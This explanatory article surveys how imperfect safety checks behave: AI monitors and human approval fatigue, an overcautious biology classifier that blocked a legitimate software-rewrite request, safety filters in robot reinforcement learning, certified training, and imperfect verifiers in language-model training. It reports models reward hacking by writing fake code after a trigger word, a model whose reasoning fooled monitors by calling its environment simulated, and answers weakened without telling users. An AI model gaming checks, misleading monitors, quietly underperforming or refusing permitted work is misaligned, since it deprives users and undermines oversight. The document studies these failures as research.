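Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the auto-mode classifier would have blocked two of the incidents. New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards also caught two, but they missed the most serious one because they accepted claims in the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated and that it was doing no real harm.

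### Reviewers who stop paying attention

Asking a person to approve every command amounts to setting the threshold at zero, so nearly every request is a false alarm. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how carefully people read them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

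The results also show that these reviewers would add little to the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Blocking every command flagged by either the classifier or the reviewers would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the reviewers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, detection would have reached 90.5%.

Specialist reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. As a result, some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more precise. Precision matters because making flags harder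 to dismiss creates more work for reviewers when most flags are wrong.

Reviewers' time limits how low a threshold can go. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to ai.rud.is, a second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 records of agents' work a week for people to read. If a team can read 50 cases a week, 5,000 alarms don't help it unless it has a good way to choose which ones to read.

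### Refused work and lower test scores

When a safeguard on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 fires, a less capable model answers instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at launch this happened to almost all biology questions, and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

The computational biologist Rob Patro maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data. On the day Fable 5 was released in June 2026, Patro asked it to plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that the safeguard immediately rejected the request and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8. Earlier Opus models had helped Patro with several similar rewrites. The request was about software engineering, but it presumably contained enough biological vocabulary to trigger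 the classifier.

At launch, Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, that they would sometimes block harmless requests and that it aimed to reduce false positives later. It was cautious because, in its own tests, the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. In August it rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. That reduction is relative to the earlier number of fallbacks, so it does not show what share of harmless biology questions still trigger one. It also does not show whether the new rules let more harmful questions through.

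Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model answers 80% of a biology test correctly, but a safeguard hands 30% of the questions to a weaker model that gets half of them right. The measured score is then 71%, or 56% if the tester counts every handover as a failure. A tester who can see the handovers can report them separately, but a hidden reduction looks the same as a lack of ability. Fortune (2026) reported that, on some requests about AI research, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't.

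Anthropic gives outside cybersecurity testers versions of its models with reduced safeguards so that they can measure capability accurately. The models in the four break-ins were running without their cyber safeguards for the same reason. Anthropic now asks testers who use such versions to isolate them from the internet by default and to watch every run with a live monitor that ends the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

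## Training controllers and classifiers when the check rejects safe behaviour

A controller trained with a safety filter learns from the filter's false alarms as well as its justified refusals. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. If the filter often blocks a safe and useful action, that action earns less, and the agent may stop proposing it. The false alarms then disappear from the logs, even though the filter would still block the action.

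### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to keep an agent to certified actions:

- Replacement: if the filter can't certify the proposed action, it executes a different one, such as a braking manoeuvre or a random certified action.
- Projection: the filter executes the certified action closest to the proposed one. If the agent wants to steer 10 degrees to the left and the filter can certify only 6, the robot steers 6 degrees.
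- Masking: the filter works out which actions it can certify, and the agent chooses only among those.

In each case the check may reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one. Masking needs more searching than replacement, which can work with a single certified action. Masking needs many, because an agent with only one or two options has little to explore. Masking also hides false alarms, because the agent cannot propose a rejected action and so never learns what reward it would have earned.

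Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated drone that had to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and ran each ten times. All three methods prevented every violation, whereas agents without a filter still committed some after training levelled off. Replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection.

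Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection filter with no solution. Projection also picks the closest certified action, which usually lies at the edge of the certified set. Acting there often left the drone with fewer certified actions at the next step, so a few bad proposals in a row could leave it with very few. The comparison is less informative about masking, because the version for continuous actions could represent the certified actions only as a box centred on the full range. Masking is much easier when the agent chooses from a short list of separate actions.

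### What the agent learns from a refusal

After the filter changes an action, the training program has to attribute the outcome to the proposed action, the action the robot executed, or both. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options. The program can record the proposed action with the reward received, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, the executed action, or both the proposed action with the penalty and the executed action.

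Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two safe routes, the first with a reward of 10 and the second with a reward of 7. The filter always certifies the second route, but its search fails on the first 40% of the time, and the robot then stops and gets no reward for that trip. The first route therefore yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so an agent that records its proposals will learn to prefer the second. That is the right choice with this filter, but the robot gets 3 less per trip than it would with a filter that raised no false alarms.

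If the filter runs a second, independent search whenever the first one fails, refusals fall to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, the better route is worth 8.4, and the agent learns to prefer it. This works only if the first search failed by chance, not because the filter's safety condition excludes the route.

Penalties can undo the improvement. If each refusal costs the agent a penalty of *c*, the better route is worth 8.4 − 0.16*c*, which is less than 7 once *c* exceeds 8.75. The table shows the value that the agent learns for the better route under each way of recording, with a penalty of 5 where there is one:

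| What the program records after a refusal | Learned value, 40% refused | Learned value, 16% refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposed route and the reward received | 6 | 8.4 |
| The proposed route, with the penalty | 4 | 7.6 |
| The executed action (stopping) and its reward | 10 | 10 |
| Both of the last two | 4 | 7.6 |

If the training data records the executed action, the refusals count against stopping, so the better route keeps its full value of 10. At a refusal rate of 40%, the agent would choose that route and earn 6 per trip, when it could have earned 7 on the other. But if someone improved the filter, the agent would already be on the better route. An agent that has settled on the worse route rarely tries the better one, so it may not detect the improvement unless its engineers make it explore again.

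In the drone experiments, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and it also beat the average of the agents without a filter. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the agent learns from actions it would hardly ever have chosen. They advise against recording the executed action with algorithms that assume all their data come from the agent's current behaviour.

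Their filter checked each action against a precomputed set of safe states, so it always accepted or always rejected a given action in a given state. A filter that searches at random may reject an action it accepted a moment ago in the same state, so the good results with penalties may not carry over to it.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A penalty for refusals makes the agent give up a good route at a lower refusal rate. Without one, the delivery robot's agent prefers the better route as long as the filter refuses it less than 30% of the time. That limit drops to 20% with a penalty of 5 and to 10% with a penalty of 20. Refusal rates also depend on the surroundings, so a penalty that works well in an empty warehouse may make the agent avoid good routes in a crowded one.

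An earlier result from Thumm and colleagues shows that the useful range of penalties can be narrow. In their button task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change the agent's use of the filter. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the filter so strongly that it performed much worse on the task.

They had more success changing risky actions in advance. Each of the agent's actions lasts several time steps, and the filter checks the robot at every step. Before the robot begins an action, their method checks the whole action and a stop after it. If that check fails, one version tries random alternatives until one passes. The other aims for the farthest point the robot can safely reach on the straight line towards its intended position.

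They tested both versions on a simulated six-joint arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. Interventions fell from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Performance didn't drop with the random version and dropped only slightly with the other. In the mobile-robot tasks, however, the random version often found no alternative that passed, and it prevented fewer interventions.

The study counts interventions but not how many of them were unnecessary, so the tenfold drop in interventions doesn't show that false alarms fell tenfold. The count also leaves out actions that the method changed in advance, some of which would have been safe. Checking a whole action requires the robot to have a clear way to stop at the end of it, even if the filter could have approved the first few steps and checked again later.

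Engineers can find some of the false alarms by saving every refused action with the robot's state at the time, then repeating the search offline with a much larger budget. If the longer search finds a path, the refusal was unnecessary. The remaining cases stay unresolved, so this method gives only a minimum number of false alarms.

### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Many researchers have assumed that a filter must limit how well an agent can eventually perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. They start from the largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe forever, and they call an action safe if it is certain to keep the robot in that set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

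1. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter executes a safe action.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

They also assume that every training run starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter and the environment don't change over time. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter in place, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. The best behaviour it can learn earns as much reward as the best possible safe behaviour, as long as it runs through the same filter.

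The proof compares the choices open to two agents. One may propose anything but acts through the filter, while the other may choose only safe actions. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for an action plus the expected value of what follows, with later rewards counting for less. Condition 1 means that φ always produces a safe action, and condition 2 means that it can produce every safe action, since the agent only has to propose it. The two agents therefore choose from the same set:

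max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a).

This holds in every state, so both agents' best achievable values satisfy the same equation. That equation has only one solution, so the values are equal.

A filter that relies on an incomplete search breaks condition 2, because it changes some actions that were already safe. If it searches at random, it isn't a fixed function φ. If it uses a stored fallback, what it executes also depends on earlier steps. The safety result still holds because the filter executes only certified actions. The agent may still converge if the refusal rates stay constant and it can observe everything that affects them, including the stored fallback. It would then converge on the best behaviour for that filter, which yields 7 per trip in the delivery example, compared with 10 under a perfect filter.

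How much reward an agent loses to an imperfect filter depends on which safe actions the filter refuses. If it always refused the route with a reward of 7 and never refused the route with a reward of 10, the agent would lose nothing. A filter with a low overall rate of false alarms can therefore do more harm than one with a high rate, if its false alarms fall on the best actions.

Oh and colleagues also used imperfect filters in their experiments, in which a simulated car had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a walled square. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and accepted the action if the car came almost to a stop. Like Bastani's shield, it tried only one fallback, so it could raise false alarms. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter used a neural network's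 estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with the two methods that trained without a filter.

On two fairly simple tasks, agents trained with either imperfect filter ended up with at least as much reward as agents trained without one. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter got clearly more reward and learned faster, probably because it spent less time on crashes. The theorem doesn't explain why the filters didn't noticeably reduce reward, but they may have allowed nearly all the actions that mattered.

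### Controllers that come to depend on the filter

An agent that trains with a filter can learn to leave safety to it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight slightly larger than the area it was allowed to use. Their penalty grew with the square of the filter's correction, so a small correction cost the agent little. They then tested each controller with the filter and without it. The highest possible score was 250:

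| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the controller could hardly follow the path without the filter. With a penalty weight of 10, it scored the same with and without the filter, but slightly lower than the best filtered controller. Every controller, including this one, broke the drone's limits when it flew without the filter, so a good score without the filter is not a reason to remove it.

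By contrast, controllers trained without a filter scored worse when the filter was on, because they kept proposing actions that it then corrected. Training with the filter raised the filtered score from 200.2 to as much as 214.1, and on a real drone the gain was up to 20%. It also reduced the share of training steps that broke a limit from 82.8% to about 0.2%. Violations were still possible because the filter treated the limits as slightly flexible. Each simulated training step took about five times as long with the filter.

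In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from training with the filter on. Their system, also called FAITH, learns both the filter and the controller. One network estimates the worst harm that would follow an action even if the robot did its best afterwards. Another changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping that estimate below a limit. The controller then trains through this filter on the task reward alone, with no penalty for corrections.

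In a task where a simulated car drives in circles, FAITH scored 19.2 and stayed safe in every test. When Zhang and colleagues trained the controller without passing its actions through the filter, the score fell to 9.0, even though the car still used the filter in testing. They also replaced the correcting network with a search that sampled 1,025 actions and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. The search was 18 times slower, and the share of safe runs fell to 96.9%.

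FAITH also worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk at a given speed and keep clear of areas that stood for people. With FAITH, the robot entered such an area in 2 of 4,096 runs, compared with 804 without a filter, and it kept 97% of the unfiltered score. In another test, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. It kept clear in 85% of those runs, sometimes by falling over, away from the protected area.

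FAITH accepts an action when a network predicts that the action will do little harm. Unlike a filter that searches for a braking path, FAITH produces no witness that the action is safe, so it can accept unsafe actions as well as reject safe ones. Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to an ideal version of their filter and state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the real one. If a robot needs a guarantee, a certifying filter would still have to check FAITH's actions.

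### Training image classifiers to pass a check

Classifiers also adapt to the false alarms of the check they train with. A common goal is to prove that no small change to an image's pixels can change the label a network gives it. Bound-based verifiers attempt this by calculating outer limits on the network's scores.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and upper limit for each number in the network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) explains that this method ignores dependencies between those numbers. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives limits of −2 and 2. It therefore raises a false alarm if the specification requires the output to stay below 1.

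In certified training, the network learns from these limits. For each training image, the program takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. It then adjusts the weights as if the network had produced those scores. This trains the network both to classify images correctly and to be easy to certify.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose part of a network calculates wx − wx, where w is a weight. The output is always 0, but the limits are −2|w| and 2|w|, so training shrinks w to tighten them. If the network also needs w to recognise images, it becomes less accurate. Like the delivery robot, it loses something useful because the check can't certify it.

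In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues compared certified training with adversarial training, which searches for pixel changes that fool the network and trains on the ones it finds. With certified training, the error rate on unaltered images was up to 25 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, up to 35 points higher on the harder Tiny ImageNet, and at most 2 points higher on handwritten digits.

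Certified networks also made more errors than adversarially trained ones on attacked photographs, by up to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. This comparison may make adversarial training look better than it is, because De Bartolomeis and colleagues counted an image as an error only if their attacks succeeded, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is safe. The error counts on unaltered images don't have this problem because they don't depend on attacks.

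The disadvantage grew with the size of the pixel changes that the network had to withstand. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this to units in the network that output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The verifier can treat such a unit exactly if its possible inputs are all positive or all negative, but has to approximate if they include both. Larger pixel changes increase the number of units that it has to approximate.

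### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Tighter limits cause fewer false alarms, so they ought to make better training signals. Jovanović and colleagues found the reverse when they trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of limits. They measured tightness by how many images each kind could certify on an ordinary network as the permitted pixel changes grew:

| Limits used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
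| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The problem lies in the training process. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best possible weights, limits that are tighter in every case would never do worse than looser ones. But real training adjusts the weights in small steps that follow the slope of the error, and the tighter limits can make that slope misleading.

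*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single unit. The unit adds a weight w to an input x between −1 and 1, replaces a negative result with 0 and then adds 1. For any w below 1, the lowest possible output is 1. DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, correctly gives this minimum as 1 when w is zero or negative. When w is between 0 and 1, it gives w because it switches to a different approximation.

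DeepPoly's lower limit is 0.01 at w = 0.01 and 1 at w = −0.01. A program that adjusts w to raise the limit, starting from w = 0.01, would follow the slope and increase w, although decreasing it slightly to −0.01 would have given the correct value of 1. Interval arithmetic happens to give the right answer on both sides of the jump. Large networks contain many such jumps, and the tighter limits can also change more erratically when the weights change slightly.

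Training with tighter limits doesn't always give worse results. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that tighter limits did better on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by at most 2/255 of its range. Tighter limits also did better when the total size of the change was restricted, rather than the change to each pixel. A team should therefore compare several kinds of limits on its own task, at the perturbation size it cares about.

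To smooth out the jumps, Balauca and colleagues average the error over many small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, DeepPoly with ordinary training certified 90.04% of images, fewer than the 91.23% for interval arithmetic. With smoothing, DeepPoly reached 91.88%. The random changes have to be the right size. In one of their networks, changes of about 0.000001 left a misleading dip in the error, changes of 0.00005 removed it, and changes of 0.0005 flattened the error so much that training had almost no slope to follow.

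The gain over interval arithmetic was less than one percentage point, so smoothing doesn't recover most of the lost accuracy. The leading methods that Balauca and colleagues describe instead kept interval arithmetic but deliberately made its limits too narrow during training, and combined them with adversarial training. These limits are unsound, so they can't be used to prove anything about the network, but they restrict it less while it learns. This is acceptable as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network. If the limits were narrowed too far, the verifier will certify fewer images, but it won't issue a false proof.

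## Training language models on the verdicts of incomplete verifiers

A check's mistakes can also affect what a language model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. If the verifier is a one-sided check, whoever trains the model has to decide what reward to give unresolved answers, and a mistake in that choice affects every training step.

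A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

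If two of the eight answers pass, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Two ways to reward an unresolved answer

A developer can choose to reward only answers that a checker has proved right, for example with a formal proof or by showing that they equal a reference answer. This produces false alarms, because right answers that the checker can't prove get no reward. For code, developers more often reward a program if it fails no tests. This misses violations, because a wrong program gets the full reward if the tests don't expose its bug.

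The surveyed error rates mostly fit this pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematical answers accepted by rule-based checkers are right, but that these checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a much larger set of tests rejects. One language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

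### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier rejects a right answer with probability *a* and accepts a wrong one with probability *m*, whatever the answer looks like. Right answers then earn 1 − *a* on average and wrong answers earn *m*. The difference is

J = 1 − *a* − *m*,

or one minus the false-alarm rate and the missed-violation rate.

If a share *c* of the answers is right, the average reward in a large group is *m* + *c*J. Subtracting it leaves, on average, J(1 − *c*) for a right answer and −*c*J for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier these would be 1 − *c* and −*c*, so random errors multiply the signal by J. At J = 0 the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

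For a proof search that never accepts a wrong answer, J equals d, the probability of detecting a proof, and for a set of tests that never rejects a correct program, J equals the probability of detecting a bug.

The formula describes an average over large groups. A small group may contain no rewarded answers, in which case it provides no training signal. If 20% of a model's answers are right, a group of eight has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of containing no right answer. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, only 12% of answers receive a reward, and the chance that a group has no rewarded answer rises to 36% (0.88⁸). The developer would need 14 answers per problem to bring that chance back to 17%.

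More answers to each problem help only if the false alarms are independent. If the verifier rejects every right answer on 40% of the problems and none on the others, half of all groups get no reward, and extra answers to the rejected problems don't help. In practice, false alarms seem to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it.

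Missed violations do the most harm on hard problems. If a model is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, about five in six rewards go to wrong answers. The average update still favors right answers, because J (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is 0.95, but any single update is likely to reinforce a mistake.

### What the 38% figure measures

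Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a common rule-based checker rejects right answers. They had a model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The usual causes were differences in language, formatting or notation, such as writing an interval as an inequality.

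The figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all "model-generated responses". There were about a million answers, four to each problem, so the false alarms are at most about 9% of all answers. The false-alarm rate, which is needed for J, is the share of *right* answers that the checker rejects. That rate would be about 10% if nearly all the remaining answers were right and accepted, and higher if many of them were in the wrong format.

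Xu and colleagues hand-checked 200 of the 87,000 answers they had counted as false alarms and agreed with the label on 199. That supports their labels, but it doesn't show how many other false alarms the two models missed.

The problem was worse in training on 5,000 hard problems, where an average of 20% of the answers at each step were false alarms. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models.

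### Errors that a model can learn

A model can't learn to exploit a random error, but it can learn to avoid or trigger one that depends on what it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by building errors into an otherwise exact verifier. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then measured their true accuracy on 500 new problems:

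| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of setting out formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
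| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

Avoidable false alarms mostly delayed learning. The models first stopped using the rejected layout, then improved at arithmetic. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Egashira and colleagues say random errors also cause a delay, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with 50% random false alarms. It might have caught up with more training, but the run ended at 500 steps.

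Missed violations that the models could learn to produce did much more damage. When the verifier accepted nearly right answers, the models soon gave them almost every time. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving, which the paper calls a plateau.

The two keywords led to different outcomes because models wrote different things after them. After "Certainly", a model usually did the sum properly, but after "python" it wrote fake code and made up the output. Because the keyword guaranteed a reward and careful arithmetic did not, training replaced the arithmetic with fake code, and accuracy then collapsed.

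To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases linked to worse answers caused collapse, while phrases linked to better answers usually caused a plateau. Rare phrases linked to worse answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. Two phrases had almost the same weak link to worse answers, but one appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start and the other in 5.9%. Training with the first ended at 2% accuracy, and training with the second at 89%.

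A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. In another test, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or answers that were slightly too low, but not both. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models did worse than when it accepted both, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

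The outcome also depends on the model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. But accepting nearly right answers made its accuracy fall at most of the tolerances tested, while the other models had only plateaued.

These errors were planted in one simple task, but training can also collapse with ordinary verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed because the model being trained found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted.

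### When false alarms cover a whole subject

Qwen could still earn rewards from the verifier that rejected English because it sometimes wrote right answers in another language. But if a verifier rejects every right answer in a subject, as a prover would if it couldn't handle geometry at all, every answer in that subject gets a reward of 0 and every advantage is zero. Egashira and colleagues argue that training on such a subject can at best plateau, though they did not test this.

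An average over all subjects can hide the problem. Suppose geometry accounts for 10% of the right answers, and the prover can't confirm any of them but works perfectly on everything else. J is 0.9 overall but 0 in geometry. If the verifier also accepts one wrong geometry answer in a hundred, J for geometry is −0.01. Training then rewards only wrong geometry answers, which makes the model worse at geometry.

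The same reasoning applies when another response reliably earns a reward. If a safety grader rejected every harmless answer about laboratory biology but accepted refusals, the model would probably learn to refuse such questions, even before a deployed monitor blocked any answers.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Missed violations don't always cause a plateau or collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 MBPP exercises, rewarding one using the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time, and tested both on new exercises.

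The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new exercises, however, the model trained on weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The harm was small even though about half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set were really wrong. (The others failed because of faults in the tests or differences that didn't matter.)

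These errors were specific to individual exercises. Writing a faulty program that passes a weak test in one exercise doesn't teach a model how to pass the tests in another, whereas a keyword works in every exercise. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share of the rewards did not grow during training. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to look for weak tests.

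A small audit before training can find most of the weak test sets. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The counts correlated strongly (0.80) with where wrong rewards later appeared. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test sets would remove about half of these rewards.

### Whether more training repairs the damage

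In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue that random verifier errors slow learning but don't change its final result, as long as J is above zero. In their equations, the share of wrong answers keeps falling towards zero, and they expect training with a verifier with J = 0.5 to take roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect one.

Experiments by Rad and colleagues confirm the predicted direction of learning but not the predicted end point. They trained a model with an initial accuracy of 12.8% on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps. Accuracy rose to 20.8% with a perfect verifier, 18.6% with J = 0.7, and 14.6% to 16.0% with J = 0.3. It hardly changed at J = 0 and fell to 0.16% at J = −0.1. No model trained with an imperfect verifier matched the one trained with a perfect verifier in that time, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether any would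 have with more training.

Their own analysis also includes a case in which more training wouldn't help. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. Learning then stops where the pull of the rewards balances the penalty. A smaller J weakens that pull, so the gap in accuracy is permanent.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) tested whether more computation closes the gap by training two small Qwen models on school-level word problems and increasing the number of answers per problem. The gap persisted, and each increase in computation helped much less than the one before. But the experiment added answers rather than training steps, so it doesn't refute Rad and colleagues' prediction about longer training.

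The two studies also disagree about which error is worse. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues got 16.0% with false alarms alone and 14.6% with missed violations alone, whereas the ICML study found that false alarms did more harm. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the difference. For groups of eight with 14% right answers and J = 0.3, false alarms alone leave about 34% of the clean signal and missed violations alone leave 27%. With 86% right answers, these figures swap. Rad and colleagues' model got few problems right, and the ICML study's models probably got many more right because their problems were easier.

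Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated a lot of random verifier error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP coding problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the 89% reached without reversals. At 30%, it was about two points below that baseline, and at 40%, the best score was eight points below. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

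This kind of error is unusually mild. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if 20% of groups are reversed, the average signal is 60% of normal and still points in the right direction. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed results for individual answers or tests, an error rate of only 10% lowered the best score by about four to five points, even though J was higher. One likely reason is that in a group of 16 failures, a single wrong reward gives that answer an advantage of 3.9, while reversing the whole group gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

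They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90% with real tests. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while real performance fell. They did only one run per judge, so the comparison doesn't show which of the judge's errors mattered.

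Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found larger losses from uncorrected errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors in that study depended on whether an answer was right and sometimes on its format. Scores also fell outside mathematics, with one Llama model dropping from 73.9% to 43.9% on a set of general science questions.

The studies disagree partly because they used different models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of rewards were reversed, compared with 76% without errors, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to the models' earlier training. Qwen's mathematics models had already been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, and Llama behaved more like Qwen after further training on mathematics.

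Qwen's results on older benchmarks also need care, because a benchmark whose problems the model has already seen can make almost any verifier look good enough. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised one Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem in the benchmark, that model could complete 55% of the problems, so it had probably seen many of them already.

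The training setup explains more of the differences. A study with a fixed number of steps and a penalty for moving away from the original model found losses of up to 30.7 points from random errors. Restoring a standard limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points in a short test. More training is therefore a reasonable remedy when errors are random, J is clearly positive and no such penalty keeps the model close to the original. It doesn't help in a subject where the verifier never accepts a right answer, and it makes things worse when the model is learning to produce violations that the verifier misses.

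### Rechecking rejected answers

The simplest remedy for false alarms is to check rejected answers a second time. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. Using TinyV added 6% to the training cost and raised two Qwen models' average scores on four benchmarks by 2.6 and 2.8 points.

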